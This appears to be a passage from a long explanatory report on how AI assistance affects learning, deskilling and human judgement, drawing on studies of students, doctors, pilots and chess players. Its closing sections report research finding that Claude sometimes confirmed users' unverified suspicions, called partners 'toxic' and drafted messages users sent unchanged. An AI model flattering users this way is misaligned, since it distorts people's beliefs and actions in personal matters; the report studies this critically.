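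The programmers who used AI scored 17 per cent lower on the quiz. They were not significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to the assistant. AI did help people finish. All 26 who had it completed the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults in code). The programmers without AI ran into more errors and fixed them themselves, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learnt more. Screen recordings fit this explanation. They show six ways of using the assistant, with very different results.

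| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find or fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
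| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The people who handed their errors to the AI took the longest and learnt the least. Those who asked only about concepts met plenty of errors and fixed them alone, yet finished almost as quickly as those who had the AI write everything. But these groups are tiny, and the best score comes from two people. Participants also chose their own methods, so the differences in the table may partly reflect how careful they already were as learners. The overall gap of 17 per cent is more reliable because access to the AI was randomly assigned, but it comes from one short task and a quiz taken immediately afterwards.

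### Giving up

Liu and colleagues were more worried by the skipped problems than by the lower scores, because a learner can learn something from a wrong answer but gets no practice from skipping a problem. They suggest two explanations for the skipping. People who get answers in seconds may come to expect every problem to take seconds, so working alone feels slow and they turn to the AI more readily the next time. People who never work alone may also fail to discover how much they can do, and so give up on problems they could have solved.

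Their experiments did not test either explanation, and there is a more mundane one. Liu and colleagues paid everyone the same however well they did, so people who had just lost a perfect helper had little reason to bother with the last three problems. In the second experiment the comparison group also lost a sidebar, but it held only worked solutions they had already seen, so they would not have missed it much. The extra skipping might therefore reflect a few minutes of annoyance rather than a lasting change in how hard people try. Only a longer experiment could show which it is.

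### Twelve weeks of chess

Poulidis's *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes an experiment that followed more than 200 chess club members for twelve weeks. They all trained on the same app, against a computer opponent set to their level. When a position offered an especially good move, the app alerted the player without revealing the move. If the player missed it, the app then showed and explained it. One randomly chosen group could also press a button at any time to see the best move.

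Players without the button improved by 64 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for players with it. Those with the button also played fewer training games. They used it sparingly at first, but by the end they pressed it every three or four moves, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*. The difference in skill was still there weeks after training ended. Both strong and weak players overused the button, and a love of chess protected them only a little.

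The players knew the drawback of using the option. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) shows that an extra option can hurt even someone who is free to ignore it, if resisting temptation takes effort. In the paper's mathematical model of a junior researcher, AI can make the researcher worse off even if the researcher never uses it. But in the same model, AI sometimes leads the researcher to acquire more skill.

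The chess trial shows that answers on demand are a much worse way to learn than hints at well-chosen moments. It does not show that AI makes people worse at chess, since both groups had help from AI and both improved. Glessmer (2026) points out that both groups also learnt more than club members who had no access to the app, although that comparison was not randomised.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) explains that such comparisons need care because a person who practises with AI may end up behind someone who practised without it but ahead of someone who did not practise at all. Which comparison matters for Helen's son depends on what he would do without the AI. He will probably learn less from being given the answers if he would otherwise struggle through his equations, but if he would give up after the second one, a worked solution may be the only algebra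 he sees that evening.

### Thirty months in a Chinese county

Unlike adults in a paid experiment, teenagers doing homework can use whatever AI they like for as long as they like. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 secondary-school students in one county in central China over thirty months. By June 2025 about 80 per cent of them had started using AI. For each student who started, the researchers compared the change in marks afterwards with the change over the same period among students who never used AI.

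Within about six months, AI users' homework marks rose by 18 per cent, and their average time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45. But their marks in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 per cent. Entrance exams cover several years of work, so the damage there took longer to appear. Students who had used AI for two years or more scored 24 per cent lower on the senior high school entrance exam and 18 per cent lower on the college entrance exam.

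These figures are alarming, but nobody assigned AI to these students at random. A boy who loses interest in school may start using AI and stop studying in the same month, and his marks would then fall even if the AI had no effect. Strömberg and colleagues have fairly strong evidence against this explanation. Before the future users started using AI, their marks had moved in step with everyone else's, and hardly any student who did not use AI had such a large fall in six months. The starting dates are less reliable because the students reported them, though teachers had asked them to check when they had registered their accounts.

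The size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction. The users saved two to three hours of homework a week, only 5 or 6 per cent of their total study time, yet their exam marks fell by a fifth. Strömberg and colleagues reply that doing exercises teaches more than most other kinds of study, that students who skip them may follow less in class, and that they probably hand other schoolwork to AI too. These explanations are plausible, but a fifth is still a large drop to attribute to two or three hours a week.

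Some details support the idea that students did worse because they practised less. Those who used AI for an hour a week or less lost 5 per cent on their exams, while those who used it for five hours or more lost 30 per cent. After more than five months of use, 81 per cent of users finished their homework faster than almost anyone without AI, and got excellent homework marks but poor exam marks. The users who still spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well as them in exams, even though they had not been better students beforehand.

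The harm also shrank as AI improved. In early 2023, students who had been using AI for five months scored about 25 per cent lower than they otherwise would have. By June 2025 the loss was 16 per cent. Postman's rule that the harm grows with the technology predicts the opposite. Students or teachers may have been adapting to AI, although the remaining loss suggests they had not fully adapted.

### Why learners may not notice

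A fall of this size apparently caused no uproar in this county, though it ought to have. Each teacher saw only one subject, where big drops are less rare, and the homework was better than ever. The students' marks also slid gradually, over several months. Strömberg and colleagues add that students tend to take struggle as a sign that they are learning badly. A student who gets smooth explanations and quick answers may therefore feel that things are going well.

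Success with AI is also a poor guide to what a person can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 adults puzzles that required putting six objects in the right order. In the middle stage, most could ask a helper, which was always right, to place one object. Predictions of how people would do alone, based on their speed and accuracy in that stage, were too high for those who had asked for help and too low for those who had not. A parent who judges a child's ability by homework done with AI is likely to make the same mistake.

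Learners sometimes judge their own learning accurately, though. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who worked without AI reported learning more than those who used it, and they had learned more.

### Trials in which people kept some of the benefit

Contractor and Reyes tested their model on 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont and found that students who could use AI learnt more. Each student had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. The researchers randomly chose who could use AI. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, the AI group got 63.5 per cent of the questions right, compared with 56.3 per cent for the other students. A week later, all the students took another test without AI, and the AI group still scored 3.9 percentage points higher. The essays that the AI group wrote without AI that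 week were also somewhat better.

Some of the first gain probably came from cheating. Students in the AI group broke the test rules more often, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for about a fifth of the gain. Nobody broke the rules in the session a week later, but its results are less certain, because a gap in test scores at least as large as the one they found would turn up about seven times in a hundred even if AI had no effect.

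Most of the students who used AI had asked it mainly to explain things, and they kept much of their advantage. Those who had it do the work handed in excellent essays on the first day but wrote slightly worse ones than the comparison group a week later. This is what the model predicts, although these students had also chosen how to use AI, and only 9 per cent of the users had it do the work.

Students who had used AI in this experiment thought, on average, that it had raised their score on the second test by 3 points, which is close to the truth. Students who had not used it thought it would have raised theirs by more than 25 points.

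Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, also found no harm once people no longer had the AI. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to work out what was wrong in an imaginary business and write to the boss about it, with or without AI. The AI improved the replies a great deal, especially those from people with less education. Everyone then answered questions about the case without AI. Among the less educated, those who had used AI did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores are spread), than those who had not. Among the more educated, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

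This is an easier test than the Turkish exam because the questions were about the same business that people had just studied. They could answer by remembering what the AI had said about it, without getting better at solving business problems. Effort mattered here too. People who relied heavily on AI wrote good replies even if they hardly tried, but they did much better on the later questions only if they had also worked at the task themselves.

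These trials' findings are not unusual. Contractor and Reyes averaged the results of 14 other studies and found that AI raised test scores by 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student in the middle of a class of 100 up about eight places. However, many experiments use specially built tutors or compare AI with something other than ordinary study, so the average is weak evidence of how a free chatbot would affect a fourteen-year-old's learning.

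Differences in study time may explain much of the disagreement between the Vermont and Chinese results. The Middlebury undergraduates had a fixed period and used nearly all of it, with or without AI. Those with AI spent slightly less time writing and slightly more reading. The Chinese students could stop when they finished their homework, and most stopped early. AI may help students learn more per hour but also lead them to study for fewer hours. Contractor and Reyes stress that the Middlebury trial measures only the first effect, and they do not claim that wider use of AI would raise learning overall.

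### Whether better design removes the cost

If losing practice causes the harm, designers can try to preserve it. The guided tutor in Turkey did this by refusing to give answers, and it avoided nearly all of the damage. Students who used it did far better during practice, but afterward they knew no more than students with a textbook. In Liu's second experiment, people who asked for hints also did about as well as people without AI, as did the Chinese students who kept working for as long as before. The help did not harm any of these groups, but they showed no extra learning on tests.

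AI can sometimes help students learn more. Strömberg and colleagues describe a trial at Harvard in which first-year physics students learnt more, and in less time, from a carefully designed AI tutor than from a class built around active exercises, which is a demanding comparison. But these students were highly motivated, and the tutor was built for their course.

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers discouraged some learners from taking answers from an AI and compared them with others who used the same AI freely. The methods included hints, set sequences of questions, written advice and a rule that students must take notes. In four of the six, the guided learners scored higher afterwards, usually by between 0.13 and 0.22 standard deviations and in one case by 0.78. In the other two, one of which used a specially designed tutor, guidance made no clear difference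 to what people learnt. Because both groups in these comparisons used AI, the results can't show whether guided AI is better than ordinary practice without AI.

Refusing to give answers also has drawbacks. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research suggesting that weaker students may become discouraged or come to depend on the system more. Students can also open another chatbot. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and a firmer warning only reduced this to about 25 per cent.

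A softer approach is to leave the answers available but charge for them. Wu and colleagues deducted points, which were worth money, each time someone asked for help with a puzzle. People made 6.7 requests on average when each cost 0.1 points, and 3.3 when each cost 0.18. People charged the higher price also improved more, though still less than people with no helper. These differences could easily be chance in such a small study. The evidence was clearer that people improved more when they spent more of their time thinking before they asked. Once the researchers had allowed for this, the number of requests made no difference. If that holds up, a delay may work better than a price. Knowledge at Wharton suggests making students wait thirty seconds for a hint.

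Maier and colleagues tested rewards and feedback with 704 people practising fractions. Some earned ten points for a correct answer if they had asked the AI for no more than general guidance, but one point if they had asked for the full solution. The rewards had no effect. Others saw messages between problems telling them how much help they had been asking for and what that meant for their skill. The messages cut the odds of asking for a full answer by about half and raised the odds of solving a test problem alone by about half. Those figures compare AI users who saw the messages with AI users who did not, so they do not show that practising with AI and the messages was better than practising without AI.

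This result is promising because the messages address people's tendency to misjudge their own learning and leave them free to choose. But the chess players already knew that the button was bad for them, and they still pressed it more and more. The messages may work for a quarter of an hour but lose their effect over a term, and nobody has yet tested them for that long.

Someone also has to choose these designs. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* observes that students had started using ordinary AI on their own while experts were carefully building and testing educational tools. Helen can tell her system to give her son only hints with his algebra, and it will do so if it follows her intentions. But on Wednesday night her son wants to be finished, and he can use the chatbot on his phone, which will follow his intentions.

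## What help from AI does to people who are already skilled

Helen, unlike her son, risks losing a skill she already has. Engineers met this problem decades ago in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a plant because they think its human operators are unreliable, then rely on the same operators to take over when the automation fails. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may have become a beginner again. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual.

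Knowledge fades as well, because people most easily remember what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the operators of her day relied on skills they had gained by running plants by hand, which the next generation would never have. She also described a problem that affects even people in full practice. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for this. Helen would have the same problem if her system went down an hour before a deal closed and she had never read the contract.

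Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies her argument to people who oversee AI agents.

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, put the irony into a formula. In their model, a firm uses an AI that is better than its worker but fails with probability π. The firm chooses h, the share of the work in which it keeps the worker involved. The worker loses skill at a rate γ when the AI does the work alone, and gains skill at a rate φ by staying involved with an AI that sometimes fails. Skill then stays constant when

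h = γ / (φπ + γ).

The failure rate π determines both how often the firm needs the worker's skill and how often the worker gets to use it. As the AI becomes more reliable, π falls and h rises. With the values Singh and colleagues use in one illustration (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), a worker has to be involved in 86 per cent of the work to stay in practice if the AI fails one time in ten, and in 98 per cent if it fails one time in a hundred.

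These figures depend on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. *The Institutional Window* (2026) considers what happens if people also learn by checking output that turns out to be correct. If checking taught them as much as dealing with a failure, the same worker would need to be involved in only 38 per cent of the work, however reliable the AI became. The paper argues that checking probably teaches them far less, because people who check a machine tend to accept its output.

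### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence about modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancers. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it only on randomly chosen days.

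*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that experienced doctors found adenomas less often when working without AI after it had been introduced. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) in examinations done without the software. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

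Critics have proposed several other explanations for the fall in the detection rate. The patients in the second period were about three years younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall was about as large after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, so these differences do not explain it.

The doctors' workload is a more serious problem. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free time to see people on their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain that the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues could not check this because they had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel as they withdrew the camera. A heavier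 workload would also have affected the days with AI, and on those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations. That rate is lower than before the software arrived, though chance could explain the difference.

The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. So most of the overall fall came from a few doctors who had started far above the rest. An unusually good three months is often followed by more ordinary ones, with or without AI.

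Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, add that the study's other measures did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection seems weaker, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The number of advanced adenomas did not change, but these are rare, and a doctor whose attention slips is likely to miss small growths first.

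Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that they became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes move around the screen less when AI is helping them, and this habit might persist when it is off. In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They think doctors may stop scanning every frame and pay more attention to, for example, whether they have seen the whole bowel. In their view, this is dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two of his co-authors described their work as "hypothesis-generating", which seems right.

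### Newer colonoscopy studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across. This is a rougher measure than the Polish one, because not every polyp is an adenoma.

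| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors performed about as well after using AI as they had before. The experienced doctors hardly changed.

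Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. That difference would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. But AI had not helped the experienced Norwegians, and some of the doctors in the trial found its sound signal irritating. People who get little from a tool probably don't rely on it much, so they would lose little when it is taken away. The trial was also too small to rule out a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors, which is close to the Polish result.

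Evidence from a Japanese hospital is more reassuring. Okumura and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) examined 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, after the hospital installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and the doctors who had been best at finding adenomas kept improving. However, doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that the study team included developers of the software.

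A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points to a different problem in the Japanese data. Doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths. If so, the harm comes from a flaw in the tool and occurs while doctors are using it, so a better tool could remove it. None of these studies shows that experienced doctors permanently lose their skill, and none is good enough to rule this out.

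### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have long worked with automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand quite well, even if they said they rarely did so. They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

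Skill at flying by hand does not last forever either. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots who flew a precise landing approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. This was not an experiment, so pilots who practised more may have differed in other ways. But the result suggests that long experience does not make up for a lack of recent practice, so Helen cannot assume that hers will protect her.

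Reading contracts is a mental skill, more like keeping track of an aircraft's position than holding the controls. Gan and Gan cite research on many kinds of skill that found people lose mental skills faster than physical ones when they stop using them. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) reports an example from office work, a study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

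Some regulators require skilled workers to keep practicing. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator has to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, or else do 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. Such rules are easy to enforce, but they don't necessarily protect the skills that fade fastest, because a pilot can make three landings without having to diagnose a failed instrument.

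### People who got better

Some skilled people have improved since machines overtook them. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. For *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used a Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The professionals' moves improved after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more previously unrecorded moves, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years.

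There was no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, and players may have memorised some of the programs' opening moves. But a Go game soon departs from any memorised sequence, so memory is unlikely to explain everything. Go professionals also have strong reasons to keep their skill, because they must play their matches alone. They use AI between matches, often to study positions they have already thought hard about, whereas Helen uses it while she is working.

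Customer-service workers can learn from the AI they use on the job. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 support agents at a software company. The agents solved about 15 per cent more problems per hour when an AI system suggested replies, which they could use, change or ignore. During unexpected outages, agents who had been using the system still dealt with customers faster than they had before it was introduced, so they had apparently learnt something from its suggestions.

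Most of the gain from this system went to less experienced agents, who had the most to learn. Singh and colleagues mention that the quality of the most skilled agents' work fell slightly. The outages are therefore good evidence that people can learn from AI while it helps them, but weaker evidence that experts keep their skill. An agent who reads a good reply before sending it sees how a better colleague would have handled the customer. Helen might learn the same way if her system drafts better than she does and she studies the drafts. If she was already better at drafting than the system, she may learn little from it and could lose much of her skill.

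### How to measure deskilling

Studies that compare people before and after they get AI cannot show whether it deskilled them, because other things change too. In Poland the doctors' workload rose, and in Japan the doctors grew more experienced. The right comparison is with what the same people could have done at the same time if they had never had AI.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define this comparison exactly. Suppose a doctor sees patients one after another, and Y is how well things turn out for the patient at time t. The "skilling effect" at time t is the average over all the doctors of

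Y(AI for every patient before t, but not at t) − Y(no AI at any time up to t).

A positive result means that the doctors learnt something from AI. A negative result means that using AI left them worse at working alone, whereas beginners with a negative result may only have learnt more slowly than they would have without AI.

Nobody can observe how the same doctor would perform both after using AI and without ever having used it, so Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that randomly assigns doctors to different schedules. Some always have AI, some never do, some start without it and get it at different times, and some start with it and lose it at different times. To find the skilling effect after twelve weeks, researchers would compare doctors who lose AI in week twelve with doctors who have never had it. Because the groups are assigned at random, a busier clinic or a change in patients should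 affect both equally.

The effect, as Wang and Baiocchi define it, includes both reduced effort and lost skill, because both make a doctor worse on the first day without AI. The trial could help separate the two if researchers kept measuring the doctors after they lost access to AI. Doctors who had only stopped paying attention might recover within days, while those who had lost a skill would presumably need longer.

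Few trials are designed this way. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of decision aids and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over repeated use. A common shortcut, switching the AI on and off at random for the same doctors, can be badly misleading. In Poland, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations before AI was introduced. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3 per cent on days with AI and 22.4 per cent on days without it. If AI caused that fall, comparing the two kinds of day makes it look useful when patients would have been better off if it had never been introduced.

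The better trial would be expensive because it needs many doctors as well as many patients. The group without AI must also go without it for months, which may be hard to enforce. Shen and Tamkin could not always stop programmers from secretly using AI during a single short task. Wang and Baiocchi assume that the tool stays the same throughout the trial, but companies now replace their leading models every few months.

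### Checking a machine that is better than the checker

Helen's skill has at least two uses once she has an AI system. She can do the work herself when the system is unavailable and check its work when it is running. Bainbridge thought such checking was nearly hopeless in some plants. Managers install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then give the operator what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", judging whether those decisions are right.

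Singh and colleagues' model supports her view. When the AI is working, a worker less skilled than it who intervenes pulls the result down towards their own level, so the firm is better off today if the worker doesn't intervene. The worker's skill is valuable only when the AI fails.

But a worse reader can still be a useful checker if she makes different mistakes. Suppose Helen's system misses one dangerous clause in a hundred and Helen misses one in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated and she really reads the contracts, then of the ten clauses the system misses in every thousand, she catches nine. If the system improves until it misses only one in ten thousand, she catches nine in every hundred thousand, but she has to read just as many contracts as before. Her checking never becomes worthless, but it may soon cost more than it saves. False alarms add to the cost, and she catches far fewer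 clauses if the ones the system misses are the ones she would miss too.

In Gan and Gan's model, human skill helps to catch errors both when an automated checker is working and when it fails. The better the checker, the less human skill adds while it is working, so the organisation spends less on maintaining that skill. In one numerical example, an organisation with an excellent checker catches 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works, and an organisation with a weaker checker catches 86.8 per cent. When the checkers first fail, the first organisation catches only 21.5 per cent of errors, while the second catches 75 per cent.

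These numbers come from assumptions, not from a real workplace, and they do not show that the better checker is a bad choice. Even if its users stayed at their lowest level throughout every failure, they would catch more errors overall unless the checker was out of action for nearly a fifth of the time. In the model, the organisation starts retraining at once and makes up most of the difference within ten periods. The danger is greatest when a short failure can do enormous harm, as in a reactor or an aircraft, because retraining comes too late and the organisation has to hold skill in reserve. Gan and Gan calculate that if people lose a tenth of their ability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, an organisation must start with 37 per cent more ability than it needs.

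Helen's firm can tolerate an outage more easily than a reactor can. If her system goes down for an afternoon, most of her clients can wait until the next morning, and she might keep a second system from another company for urgent work. She probably only needs to read well enough to handle whatever cannot wait, rather than as well as she did at her best. That standard is much easier to keep, but she won't know whether she still meets it unless she sometimes reads a contract without the system and checks what she missed.

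## Handing judgement to an AI system

Most of the tasks so far, such as finding a dangerous clause in a contract, have had right answers. Helen's message to her brother about their mother is harder to check. Whoever writes it has to decide why he visits so rarely, what they both owe their mother, and whether to plead or insist. If the system decides these things and Helen accepts its answers, she may not lose any skill a researcher could measure, but the message may no longer express her own judgement.

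### A message to a partner

Sharma and colleagues' idea of situational disempowerment fits cases like this. Anthropic, which makes Claude, illustrates it with a man, here called Tom, who is going through a difficult time in his relationship and asks an AI whether his partner is manipulating him.

The AI has heard only Tom's side. If it agrees with him and he is wrong, he now has a false belief about his partner. If he has always cared more about talking things over than protecting himself, but accepts the AI's advice to put protecting himself first, his value judgement is no longer his own. If the AI then drafts an angry message and he sends it unchanged, he may have acted against his values.

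One of these can happen without the others. Tom may understand his partner well and know that he himself wants to stay, but be so tired that he sends a draft that sounds like a farewell. Sharma and colleagues judge by outcomes, so Tom counts as disempowered even though he could have written a better message himself. By the same standard, he is not disempowered if the draft expresses what he really wants to say, even if the AI wrote every word.

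### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small model removed conversations where the problem was very unlikely to arise, such as purely technical work, and those where the user meant harm. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion.

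For beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic counted as mild and confirming a delusion as severe. For value judgements and actions, the rating depended more on how much the user handed over. Asking now and then for Claude's opinion on a question of values was mild, while relying on it for moral judgement as a matter of course was severe. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
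|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The averages are low partly because about 40 per cent of the conversations were about software, where there was hardly any risk. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 per cent of those about health, had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion.

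In the worrying conversations about beliefs, Claude agreed with what users already suspected, in words such as "CONFIRMED", far more often than it made things up. These suspicions were usually about what somebody else was thinking or feeling. In the conversations about values, it called people's partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users rarely objected. In those about actions, it mostly wrote complete scripts, sometimes with instructions to wait three or four hours before sending the next message. Users usually asked for all this, and Anthropic describes them as giving up their judgement voluntarily, with Claude going along with it.

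### Potential and harm

A conversation can have the potential for distortion without distorting anything. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and largely determines what the patient knows about the illness. The doctor has the power to do a lot of harm, but a good doctor doesn't use it. The researchers could not see users' real values, or usually what users did next, so they could not tell how often Claude's conversations with this potential led to actual distortion.

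The researchers also looked for signs of actual distortion. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users ended relationships or confronted people as a result. In about 1 in 5,600, the user seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then saying "it wasn't me". The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgements that week. They think the true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may not come back to tell the chatbot, and someone who has absorbed a chatbot's values may never realise it.

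The rates could also be too high. Opus 4.5 came within one level of the human raters' verdict more than 95 per cent of the time, but this test counts a moderate case labelled severe as a success. Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly labelled just 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 1 in 1,300.

The ratings for actions would also flag Helen. She hands over decisions about her work, money and family, which comes close to the definition of severe potential, even if every decision turns out as she would have wished.

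Even low rates can affect many conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs, about 48,000 to distort value judgements and about 17,000 to distort actions. They call the volume conservative, since ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025. But the rates are for Claude and may not hold for other chatbots, which behave differently and attract different people.

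The rates also don't measure how many people are at risk, because the researchers could not link conversations from the same person. Someone who has three conversations a day would have 1,300 in about fourteen months, so if the risk were spread evenly, most regular users would have a severe conversation every year or so. It seems more likely that a few people have them repeatedly and most have none, because distortion was much more common among users who seemed vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude or unable to manage without it.

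### Why the rate rose

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked further back using more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In this sample, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the increase, but a new model alone should have changed the figures almost at once, and the increase took several months. People also discussed risky subjects more often, but the rate rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or only the sample may have changed. As Claude made fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people would have sent in complaints about faulty code, so personal conversations would have made up a larger share of the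 sample. The researchers could not separate these explanations, so the trend is not good evidence that each new model does more damage.

### What approval ratings measure

For all three kinds of distortion, users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for it more often than to conversations in general. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had actually made judgements or done things that went against their values, but it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

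The researchers found these cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation naturally rate it badly. The fall in approval is therefore not very surprising, and it does not show that most people who act on Claude's advice come to regret it. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative, because they show that people can rate a conversation highly even when something has gone wrong.

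One explanation is that people's approval in the moment is a poor guide to their interests. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies train their models on these short-term reactions and so neglect what repeated use does to people. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes research at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, in which people sought more and more companionship from AI while enjoying it less.

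*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), also from the institute, reports a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed a personal matter, such as their health, with GPT-4o for twenty minutes, 75 per cent later said they had followed its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* adds that 60 per cent did so even when the stakes were high. The researchers found no lasting benefit to well-being. This is a reason to doubt that advice is valuable just because people follow it, though good advice can help people achieve something without making them feel better.

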